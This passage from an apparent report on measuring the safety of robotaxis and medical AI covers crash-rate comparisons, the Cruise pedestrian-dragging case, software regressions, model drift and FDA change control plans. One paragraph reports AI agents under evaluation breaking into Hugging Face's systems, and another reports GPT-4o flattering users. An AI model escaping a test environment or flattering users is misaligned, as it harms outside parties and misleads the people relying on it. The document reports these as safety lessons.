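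Claims against a driver reflect who was liable as well as who crashed, so they do not replace the count of all crashes that Koopman and Widen also want. The two measures give results in the same direction, which is useful, but outsiders cannot easily repeat the insurance studies because most claims data are private.

### Comparing crashes without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers in a national sample of police-reported crashes, so it can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Of 2,450 robotaxi incidents since 2021, 828 fell in the years for which Jang had data on human drivers. A language model assigned crash types from the companies' descriptions.

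Two differences appeared under every definition of a reportable crash used in the analysis. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up a smaller share of crashes for driverless cars, less than half the share for human drivers. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share, between 0.19 and 0.56 times the human figure.

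The mix of crash types can't show whether a fleet crashes less often. If 20 of every 100 human crashes involve turns and only 8 of every 100 robotaxi crashes do, the robotaxis may handle turns better, or they may have more crashes of other kinds. In Waymo's case, crash rates per mile help settle the question. Its cars had 85% fewer single-vehicle crashes per mile in the IIHS study and, by its own figures, 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections.

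Rear-end crashes allow a stronger inference. Each involves one vehicle striking another, so across all human drivers the two roles are equally common. If a car's chance of being struck depends only on how much it drives, the number of times it is struck can be used in place of its mileage. Among the more serious rear-end crashes, Jang found that driverless cars struck another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle struck them. Without Waymo's cars the ratio was 14 to 100, but there were so few crashes that the interval ran from 0 to 45.

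Jang also showed how much the results depend on details of the federal data. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from any other company. Towing is a poor sign of damage because companies often tow a robotaxi that can't continue by itself, even if it is barely scratched. About 42% of the apparent difference in how often crashes caused injury came from the empty cars.

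Jang's most troubling result is that the company's crash descriptions can leave out important facts. In 26 crashes, the recorded contact points showed that the robotaxi had struck the other vehicle, but using the company's accounts, the language model identified the robotaxi as the striking vehicle in only seven. The model also classified 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment as not reportable because the account never mentioned the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided that error by taking airbag deployments from a separate data field, but they relied on the same accounts for many other crashes. Jang based his rear-end result on the recorded contact points.

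### Cummings's criticism and Waymo's answers

Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University and former safety adviser at NHTSA, studied Cruise, Waymo and Zoox in California and found a relatively high number of crashes, Land Line reports. She blamed "phantom braking", where a car brakes for something that isn't there, and the cars' difficulty coping with the way people drive.

Her two human benchmarks for roads other than interstates are 224 non-fatal crashes per 100 million miles for drivers in general and nearly 1,400 for drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft. A robotaxi fleet with 500 would have about twice the crash rate of the first group and just over a third that of the second. Ride-hail drivers may crash more because they work on crowded streets, but differences in reporting could also explain part of the gap. Cruise compared its own cars with ride-hail drivers. Its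 main benchmark came from University of Michigan research that Cruise and General Motors supported, according to Cruise's *Human ridehail crash rate benchmark*. Waymo doesn't use a ride-hail benchmark because, it says, no public data source covers these drivers well enough.

Waymo does not name Cummings, but it addresses several of these points. It warns critics against comparing crashes with crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then hit each other, that is one crash in 200 miles but two crashed vehicles, or one per 100 miles. A robotaxi that covers 100 miles and then hits a human-driven car has the same rate of crashed vehicles, but it would look twice as dangerous if compared with the human crash rate. American drivers had 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles in 2022. Cummings's figure of 2.24 for drivers in general is closer to the first, so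 she may have used the lower benchmark, although her figure also covers different roads.

Waymo responds to concerns about sudden braking by saying that its figures already include every crash in which someone runs into one of its cars. In the IIHS study, other drivers rear-ended Waymos 40% less often per mile than they rear-ended human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. This is evidence against the idea that phantom braking makes robotaxis more likely than other cars to be hit from behind, but it doesn't show that the braking is harmless. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes are only 48% below the human benchmark, a much smaller improvement than at intersections, and they make up almost half of its injury crashes. Smoother braking might reduce them further.

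### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare, partly because there are several ways to count them. The police records in the IIHS study include 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. These are vehicles rather than deaths, so a two-car crash that kills one person counts twice.

At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been involved in 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million miles in the study. They were involved in none, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time. Over the 271 million miles to June 2026, the expected number rises to six. The Los Angeles Times describes two fatal crashes in that period. One was a pile-up in San Francisco that involved an empty Waymo, and the other was a collision in Arizona in which a motorcyclist hit a Waymo and was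 thrown into the road. A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August.

If those two were the only ones, Waymo had a third of the expected six. But the 95% interval for a count of two runs from a 96% reduction to a 20% increase. Six is probably too high, because the human figure includes faster roads, where crashes are more often fatal. Waymo agrees that it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths and reports them only together with serious injuries. It has now driven almost the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but their figure applies only to a fleet that has killed nobody.

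Counting deaths instead of vehicles would be misleading. At least five other vehicles were involved in the San Francisco crash, and counting the whole death against Waymo's miles leaves out the miles those vehicles drove. At the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used, 271 million miles would lead to about three deaths, so two might look like a reduction of only a third.

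Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of the three crashes, which is encouraging. But removing them from its count would make the comparison unfair unless researchers also removed human drivers who were not at fault in their crashes from the benchmark.

The company has tried to compensate for the small numbers with simulation. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the cars can prevent many familiar kinds of fatal crash, but reconstructions of human crashes can't reveal new kinds that only a robotaxi would cause.

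### Tesla, Zoox and the others

Waymo's results may not hold for its competitors, which use different software and sometimes different sensors. Tesla's cars, for example, have no lidar. William Riggs of the University of San Francisco told the Los Angeles Times that the best technology has fewer collisions than human drivers, but that nobody can yet say this of the whole industry.

Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 police-reportable driverless crashes in the IIHS study, and Waymo had 64. Without comparable mileage, these counts can't be used to rank the two companies. The researchers judged Cruise's car to be at least possibly the main contributor in 22% of its crashes, compared with 16% for Waymo. This difference could easily be due to chance.

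Zoox had only ten police-reportable crashes in the study and has reported 18 crashes of all kinds in California so far in 2026. According to Understanding Robots, Zoox has about 100 of its purpose-built vehicles, compared with about 4,000 vehicles for Waymo, and in Las Vegas the Zoox vehicles travel only between fixed destinations such as hotels and the airport. Even if Zoox published its mileage, its crash rate would describe those routes rather than city driving in general.

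Tesla is expanding faster. By October 2026 it had registered 578 Model Ys for robotaxi service in Texas, along with 158 Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel or pedals. It isn't clear how many of the Model Ys run without a supervisor inside.

If Tesla's driverless cars had as few police-reportable crashes per mile as Waymo's, about 3 million miles of driving would give a four in five chance of showing that they crash less often than human drivers. The 158 Cybercabs would cover that distance in just over six months at 100 miles a day each, but Tesla would also have to publish the mileage.

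## Investigations of single incidents

Engineers can't tell from a fleet's crash rate what to repair. By investigating a single crash, they can find the chain of events and decisions that led to the harm, and judge whether the same thing would happen again in the same circumstances. But they can't tell from one crash how common such crashes are. If a flaw has caused one crash in five million miles, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one crash every 900,000 miles to one every 200 million.

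### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The crash that ended Cruise's robotaxi service is unusually well documented. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the two into one timeline.

At 9:29 p.m. on October 2, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the street on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane first. The robotaxi's software predicted that she would clear the lane in time, so the car kept accelerating, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour while she was in it. Oncoming traffic then blocked her path, and she stopped in front of the Nissan.

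| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking; the robotaxi is doing 17.6 mph in the next lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 21.5 feet short of the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph and then runs over her |
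| +1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| +8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The robotaxi moved again because its software had incorrectly calculated where the car hit her. Just before the impact, the lidar detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car would have stayed where it was after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but after a side collision it was supposed to pull over into the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so it drove on. A camera on its left side showed her legs the whole time, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because her body was making its wheels slip, which the software treated as a fault in the vehicle. Otherwise it might have dragged her as far as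 100 feet.

Exponent found no broken part and no software malfunction that could have contributed to the crash. The design was inadequate, so every car running the same software could have done the same thing. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and stated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the car would have stayed still with an update.

### The step no attentive driver would have taken

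People also make several of the mistakes the robotaxi made. The Nissan's driver, too, accelerated towards a woman in a crosswalk. Many drivers would have failed to notice the collision in the next lane. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human would probably also have hit the woman.

Exponent wrote, however, that an alert driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened. The robotaxi waited a twentieth of a second before driving on. People do sometimes drive away after hitting someone, as the Nissan's driver did, but that is a crime rather than a failure to notice the impact.

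Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already pulling over. Koopman thinks the car should have waited for them. He suspects its designers wanted to keep cars from blocking traffic after a collision, because Cruise had been heavily criticized for stranded robotaxis. Getting out of traffic is usually sensible, but a rule that prevents many small obstructions can also cause a rare, serious injury.

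Cruise spent about three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations to find out how often the flaw could matter. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. For comparison, American roads have about one death per 100 million miles. If the estimate is right, a five-million-mile test would have had a 5% to 39% chance of revealing the flaw.

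The recall covered only what the car does after a collision. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk, even if she doesn't have the right of way, and the robotaxi had more than doubled its speed.

### Why one crash ended the service

On October 24, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to the Times of San Diego, the department said it did so because the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented their safety. In the suspension order, the department wrote that pulling over had increased the risk of further injury to the pedestrian and that the cars may not be able to respond safely (California DMV, 2023).

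Neither reason depends on Cruise's crash rate. When one human driver drives dangerously, the authorities can revoke that driver's licence, but every car in Cruise's fleet shared the flaw. Cruise's chief executive had kept the cars running after the crash, calling it an "extremely rare event" and citing the company's overall safety record. Even if he was right about the record, the cars had a dangerous flaw that Cruise had not yet fixed.

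Cruise had also lost the regulators' trust. More than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on October 3. Its representatives planned to play a video of the whole crash and let officials ask questions. In three meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise meant to mislead anyone. But the firm was working for Cruise and Cruise's owner, General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) noted that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but leaves out those of General Motors. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false report to influence the agency's investigation and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of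 California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*).

The omission also casts doubt on the company's other safety figures. Cruise claimed that this was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, which is hard to reconcile with federal records. By October 16, NHTSA had received two reports from Cruise of crashes that injured pedestrians. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the investigation, lists five collisions with pedestrians, three of which caused injuries.

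Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025. It isn't possible to tell whether the dragging alone would have ended the service if Cruise had fully disclosed it on the first day.

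### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. The child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV during the morning drop-off. Waymo said its car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact (KFI AM 640, *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near School, NHTSA Launches Investigation*, 2026). Waymo also claimed that its system reacted faster than a human would have (Carscoops, 2026).

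NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. According to its *ODI Resume* (2026), other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked cars were nearby, and the agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough in those surroundings, how Waymo intends its cars to behave around schools, and what the car did after the impact. Teoh and colleagues note that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, is also looking into the crash.

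Waymo's claim is about reaction time, but NHTSA is mainly asking what the car was doing before there was anything to react to. Resolving the two together would require working out how a human driver would have behaved from the start.

### Imagining a human driver

Investigators use a *counterfactual driver model* to compare the machine with a human driver in the same incident. They take the recorded positions and speeds, replace the machine with an imagined person, and choose the moment when that person could first see the danger. They then add a reaction time from experiments with real drivers, assume how hard the person brakes, and calculate whether the car would still have hit anyone, and at what speed.

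The result depends heavily on these choices. If the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph by braking steadily at 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity, it would have covered about 10.5 feet while braking. The table shows what would have happened to human drivers who braked equally hard but slightly later.

| Driver | Speed when the child appears | Delay compared with the Waymo | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|---|
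| Waymo | 17 mph | none | 6 mph |
| Human | 17 mph | 0.25 seconds | 14 mph |
| Human | 17 mph | 0.5 seconds | 17 mph |
| Cautious human | 10 mph | 0.25 seconds | no impact |

The Waymo did much better than an imagined human driver approaching at 17 mph. But a careful person might have passed the school at 10 mph, and would then have avoided the child despite reacting more slowly. Waymo could therefore be right about reaction times even if its car was going too fast for the situation.

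Whether a human driver would have avoided the woman in the Cruise case depends on the assumed reaction time. Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if it had started braking 0.78 seconds before it hit her. The Nissan struck her 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi did, so a human driver who saw that first collision would have had about 2.1 seconds to react. Exponent assumed that people take between 2 and 3 seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, which means that most drivers would have hit her and a few quick ones would not. It also cites research that most drivers respond to an obvious hazard directly ahead within 1.5 seconds, which would have been fast enough to stop in time. A driver who noticed nothing until she landed in the lane could not have avoided her, because even the shortest reaction time Exponent used for that moment is 1.1 seconds.

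Outsiders can redo this calculation because Cruise published the speeds and times, although Exponent relied on Cruise's data and the public version of its report is heavily redacted. Checking Waymo's claim about the Santa Monica crash would require, besides the two speeds, the child's position when first visible, the moment the car began to brake, and the reaction time Waymo assumed for a human driver. Waymo has the recordings, so the most useful check would be for federal investigators to obtain them and model several plausible human drivers, including one who slows down near schools.

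### Failures without a crash

Crash rates don't include dangerous behaviour that doesn't end in a collision. Streetsblog USA gives the examples of robotaxis passing school buses, stopping in bike lanes or getting in the way of emergency crews. It reports that in July 2026 NHTSA warned of a pattern of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. The regulator has sped up its drafting of federal performance standards, which could cover such behaviour.

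Drivers must stop when a school bus is letting children off, because a child may cross in front of it. Suppose a robotaxi fleet illegally passes 1,000 stopped buses and hits one child. Its crash record would show one failure, or none with better luck, although every pass was equally reckless. Miles are also the wrong measure of exposure, since a car that works at night may rarely meet a school bus. Regulators would learn more by comparing the share of stopped buses that robotaxis pass with the share that human drivers pass on the same streets.

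Interference with emergency crews is harder to count because the harm happens away from the car. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by three minutes and the patient dies, the car will not appear in any crash report. Cruise had a long record of interfering with emergency crews before October 2023. Koopman regards these incidents as ample warning that the company had removed its safety drivers too early, but a comparison of crashes per mile would not have included them.

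A test can also harm outsiders before any release. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, as OpenAI and METR reported the following month. The release rule depends on the assumption that failures in a controlled setting stay there. When a system could escape, its developers need evidence that the test will contain it before they measure its failure rate.

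### Would a person have avoided it?

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will judge robotaxis one crash at a time. After each dramatic crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves, and if they think so, the company will lose in public opinion. He admits that people don't have to prove they would have avoided the crash, that hindsight makes most crashes look avoidable, and that most drivers consider themselves above average.

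He lists five things the Cruise robotaxi got wrong, from speeding up towards the woman to dragging her, and asks which one readers find hardest to forgive. He expects them to choose the dragging, because no reasonable driver would have done it. As with his example of the children in school crosswalks, he suggests that the public might not accept a system with an excellent average, even one that cut annual road deaths from 40,000 to 40, if all 40 looked like deliberate killings.

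Judging each crash by whether a person would have avoided it ignores all the crashes that didn't happen, as Koopman grants. Suppose human drivers crash in one dangerous situation in 1,000 and robotaxis in one in 10,000, and that their errors are independent. In ten million such situations, people would have 10,000 crashes and robotaxis 1,000. A person would have avoided 999 of the robotaxis' 1,000 crashes, so almost every one would look like proof that the machine is worse, even though robotaxis would have 9,000 fewer crashes than people. Real errors overlap more than that, but any machine that fails in different situations from people will do badly by this standard, however rarely it fails.

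Judging crash by crash is therefore a poor way to decide on release, but it may still be a good predictor of how people will react. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes, Uber's in 2018 and Cruise's, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes, even though they may not represent how such cars usually crash. The Cruise case is weak evidence that a crash alone can have these effects, however, because the public learned about the dragging and the company's silence about it at the same time. Koopman himself accepts that people may become more forgiving if robotaxis are shown to be 10 or 100 times safer in fatal crashes, but nobody can show that yet.

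Whether an attentive person would have avoided a crash is a more useful question to engineers. If so, the information needed to avoid it was probably available at the scene, and they have a good chance of fixing the problem. Cruise had a software update to address the problem within a month after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

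## Systems that change after release

A software update like Cruise's can remove a known flaw, but it replaces the program that engineers tested. Test results can also go out of date because a system keeps learning from the people who use it, or because the world changes while the system stays the same.

To see what each change does, it helps to break the failure rate into parts. Suppose that a system's work consists of several types of case, that type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the total, and that the system fails on a fraction *eᵢ* of those cases. Its failure rate is then

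*R* = *p*₁*e*₁ + *p*₂*e*₂ + …

An update changes the values of *e* for every copy of the system at once. If the system learns in use, the values of *e* keep changing and may differ between copies, so the product no longer has a single failure rate. Even if the system is locked, changes in the world can alter the shares *p*, as with the blurred scans at a hospital with older equipment. The meaning of a case can also change, for instance when a new disease causes the same shadows on a lung scan as an old one. Then *e* rises even though the program is unchanged.

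### Learning from use

A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, so training that improves its answers on one kind of case can ruin its answers on another. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after training a small network on sums involving one and then on sums involving two. As the network learned the second set, it lost the ability to answer the first.

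A program with only two weights can forget in the same way. Suppose it predicts waiting times at a clinic by adding 15 minutes for a morning visit and 15 if staff are short. It learned these weights when every morning was short-staffed and patients waited 30 minutes. The clinic then hires more people, and the morning wait falls to five minutes. Further training lowers the morning weight to 5 but leaves the staffing weight unchanged, because the new cases include no staff shortages. When half the staff catch flu, the program predicts a morning wait of 20 minutes instead of the correct 30. Weights of 5 and 25 would have been right in both situations, but nothing in its training favored them.

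Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old cases into the new training, or by limiting how much important weights can change. Without such measures, a system that learns from its daily work is most likely to lose the skills it rarely uses. A self-driving car might go months without having to react to a child running into the road.

Users can also teach a system bad behaviour. In March 2016, Microsoft put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, where it learned partly from its conversations. Some users set out to make it offensive, it began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. Microsoft had tested Tay with varied groups of people, and its similar chatbot XiaoIce already had some 40 million users in China, but those users had not been working together to corrupt the system. Some of Tay's worst messages came from a feature that let people make it repeat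 their words, so it isn't clear how much of its behaviour was learned.

Even well-meaning users can make a system worse through their feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its changes had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. OpenAI had collected the ratings and trained the new version before releasing it, however, so GPT-4o was not learning while in use.

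Most widely used language models still have their weights frozen at release and are later replaced by other versions. Many chatbots also keep notes about a user and read them in later conversations, which can change their answers without changing any weights. A model with frozen weights may therefore behave differently for each user after a few months, and a test that starts with an empty memory won't measure this.

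### Updates that break what worked

Software engineers call it a *regression* when an update breaks something that used to work. A new version can have regressions even if its overall failure rate is lower. Suppose a developer runs two versions of a program on the same 1,000 cases:

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 925 | 25 | 950 |
| Old version wrong | 35 | 15 | 50 |
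| Total | 960 | 40 | 1,000 |

The new version makes 20% fewer errors than the old one, 40 instead of 50, but 25 of the 40 are on cases that the old version handled correctly. This matters if people have learned to work around the old version's weaknesses. Suppose nurses caught 80% of the old version's errors, so that ten reached patients. They still catch 80% of the 15 familiar errors, which leaves three, but they don't expect the 25 new ones and catch none of them. The number of errors that reach patients rises from ten to 28.

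Developers can find regressions by examining every case that only the new version gets wrong. Outsiders usually can't do this, and for driverless cars they can't even calculate a separate failure rate for each version. Suppose a fleet drives 90 million miles on older software with one crash per million miles, and then 10 million miles on a new version with two crashes per million. The fleet's overall rate is 1.1 crashes per million miles, which looks almost unchanged, even though the cars now on the road crash twice as often as before.

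Waymo's published record combines data from different software versions. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, found only three version labels in 648 crash reports, and about 99% of the reports carried the same one. That label probably covers many smaller updates, and the public data don't include the mileage for each. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal crash may also force a redesign that makes the earlier data obsolete, so the record could be least relevant after such a crash, when people most want to consult it.

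### Locked systems that get worse with age

Locked programs often become less accurate over time, even without dramatic changes around them. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. For each of the 128 combinations, they simulated 20,000 releases. In each simulation, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, measured its error on data from a later date, and divided that by its error at the time of release. The error grew with the model's age in 91% of the combinations.

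Vela and colleagues excluded datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted poorly from the start, so neither can explain the result. The decline was not always gradual. On one dataset, a neural network remained accurate for a year and then began to fail, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. In other cases, the typical error stayed fairly low but individual errors became much less predictable, a change that average error can hide.

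The 91% figure is less general than it looks because 26 of the 32 datasets came from 15 American airports and 11 large companies' shares, which tend to move together. The figure also doesn't show how much worse the models became, or whether people's forecasts would have held up better over the same period.

The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy for medical models, depends only on how well a model ranks patients by risk, so it can stay the same while the model's risk estimates get worse. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues trained seven models on hospital admissions of American veterans and followed their predictions for nine years. The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. If a hospital sends an alert whenever the predicted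 risk passes a fixed level, more and more of its alerts will be unnecessary.

### Moving to a new city

A company can also change a locked system's surroundings by taking it somewhere new. Insurers then have to set a price before they have any local crash data. To help them, Jang estimated Waymo's crash rates in four cities from June 2025 to April 2026, over roughly 116 million miles. The rates were 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix, 7.0 in San Francisco, 7.2 in Los Angeles and 10.2 in Austin. They include every crash that federal rules require Waymo to report, so they aren't comparable with police figures for human drivers.

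The true differences between cities may be smaller. Jang divided the miles according to each city's share of all the miles Waymo had driven up to December 2025. Waymo had driven little in Austin before 2025, so Austin's share of recent miles was probably larger than its share of the total, and its crash rate was probably lower than Jang calculated.

Jang then forecast crash rates for three other cities from their similarity to these four in roads, population and past crashes:

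| City | Median forecast (crashes per million miles) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Denver | 0.98 | 0.20 to 3.9 |
| Boston | 1.18 | 0.14 to 8.3 |
| Miami | 0.68 | 0.045 to 11.3 |

All three medians are well below the rate in any of the existing cities, probably because the formula for new cities leaves out the effect of the software version. In the model, the version in nearly all the crash reports raises the rate about sixfold. Including that effect would correct the medians, raising them to roughly four to seven, but it would not narrow the intervals. The upper end of Miami's interval is about 250 times the lower end.

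Jang also couldn't show that accounting for the similarity between cities improves the forecasts, and calculated that showing this would take data from about 12 cities. Local driving is more informative. In Jang's model, a first million miles in Miami without a crash would cut the median forecast by more than half, while three crashes over that distance would triple it.

### Approving changes in advance

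American medical regulators have a way to approve some changes before they happen. In a *predetermined change control plan*, a manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan has three parts:

- The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and the performance that the changed device should achieve.
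- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the program, test it and deliver the update, and which results it must achieve first.
- The *impact assessment* covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together.

The FDA reissued this guidance in August 2025. A manufacturer can release an update without another review if the change is in the plan and the manufacturer follows the protocol and meets its criteria. Otherwise the ordinary rules apply, and they usually require a review for changes this significant. Rewriting the plan generally requires a review too, and a plan may not change what the device is for.

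*Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, gives the example of an imaging system that highlights possible cancers with the help of a drug. Its plan for changes allows the manufacturer to make it faster by retraining, as long as its sensitivity and specificity stay above set levels. The manufacturer finds that the retrained system is 20% faster and just as accurate, so it may release the update. Using the system with a different dose of the drug would require a new review, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

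Regulators in other countries are considering similar plans. *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, recommends that manufacturers have a way to hold back any change that doesn't meet its criteria.

The FDA wants manufacturers to compare each changed version with the original, to keep standards from slipping over a series of updates. But a plan could allow the maker of a program like the one in the Swedish breast-screening trial to release a new version after testing it on stored mammograms, without repeating the trial. Hospitals would then have to rely on the weaker kind of study for the version they use.

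Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise a scarring lung disease on CT scans, is a recent example. Under such a plan, its maker developed a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the maker, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The first version recognised 34 of the 83 people with the disease and raised 29 false alarms, while the second recognised 37 and raised 26.

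The versions disagreed on ten patients. The totals imply that the new version classified eight of them correctly and the old version the other two. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine, so the study doesn't show that the new version is better. It only had to show that sensitivity and specificity had not fallen by ten percentage points or more, and it did. The patients' records also dated from 2005 to 2018, so the study can't show how well either version works with current scanners and patients.

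Few devices have a plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, or one in six. More than 1,247 AI devices had been authorised by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, and most of the older ones probably have no plan.

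A device can have a plan without learning in use. The FDA's guidance covers "continuous learning", where software changes the model automatically, and officials suggest that manufacturers limit how far such changes may go. But Fibresolve's engineers trained and tested a single new version themselves, and it isn't clear whether any of the 28 devices retrains itself on data from the patients it is used on. The IMDRF's principles also allow for changes that differ between hospitals. Each hospital's copy would then need its own test, and a small hospital might not have enough patients for one.

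### When to withdraw a system

A change control plan covers the changes a manufacturer intends to make. Somebody has to keep measuring failures after release to notice any other changes. In a 2024 article quoted in slides by Jessica Paulsen, an FDA official, her colleagues wrote that AI performance "should be monitored in the environment in which it is being used". *From Bench to Bedside* notes that the FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices also discusses monitoring for changes in the data. Monitoring protects people only if somebody has decided beforehand how many failures are too many.

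Suppose a robotaxi fleet drives 2.5 million miles a month and received its permit because it had two reported crashes per million miles, half the human rate of four. It should have about five crashes a month, or ten if it became as dangerous as human drivers. The regulator withdraws the cars if the number of crashes in any month reaches a fixed limit. If crashes are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives these results:

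| Monthly limit | Chance of withdrawing an unchanged fleet within a year | Chance of catching a doubled crash rate within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 10 crashes | 32% | 90% |
| 12 crashes | 6% | 66% |
| 14 crashes | 1% | 35% |

A limit of 10 crashes a month, the human figure, would remove a good fleet about one year in three. People would then drive those miles themselves and have five more crashes a month. A limit of 12 is more sensible. With that limit, it often takes several months to catch a fleet that has become as dangerous as human drivers, but such a fleet does no more harm than the drivers it replaced. A fleet that became twice as dangerous as human drivers would have about 20 crashes a month and a 98% chance of reaching the limit in the first month.

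Checking each month's count separately can miss a sustained rise in crashes. A fleet with nine crashes a month for six months would never reach any of these limits, even though its total of 54 is far more than chance would plausibly produce if 30 were expected. The regulator could catch this with a second limit on the running total.

Deaths are too rare to use for such a limit, because even at the human rate this fleet would have only about one every 40 months. If investigators of a serious failure find that every copy of the system would repeat it, the company should stop the cars or keep them out of situations like the one where it happened until it fixes the flaw.

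When a company withdraws a system after a bad update, it can reinstall the previous version within hours instead of going back to human drivers or doctors. This won't help if the roads or patients have changed, because the old version would face the same unfamiliar cases. For a system that learns in use, the company can restore an earlier version only if it has saved copies and knows how often each failed.

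## What the public and the law ask for

Regulators who set a crash limit for self-driving cars can ask the people who will share the road with them how safe the cars should be. Most people want the cars to be much safer than the average driver, but it's less clear how regulators should use that answer.

### How much safer people want the cars to be

Most drivers think they are better than average, which psychologists call the *better-than-average effect*. ProgramBusiness reports that 73% of drivers said so in an older survey by AAA, an American motoring organisation. They could be right, because a few reckless drivers can raise the mean crash rate enough for most drivers to beat it, but no more than half can beat the median.

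Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, asked American drivers online how safely they drive and how safe a self-driving car should be. Most wanted the car to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow such cars on public roads. The answer about public roads is the most relevant to a release rule because it concerns what other people may use.

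In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) estimated how many times safer self-driving cars must be from the risks people said they would accept, rather than asking them for a number. They surveyed 499 people in China. Each person rated how acceptable they found a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. About half rated the risks of ordinary traffic, and the rest rated those of a future in which cars drive themselves. The risk that a given share of people would accept was four to five times lower for self-driving cars than for ordinary traffic.

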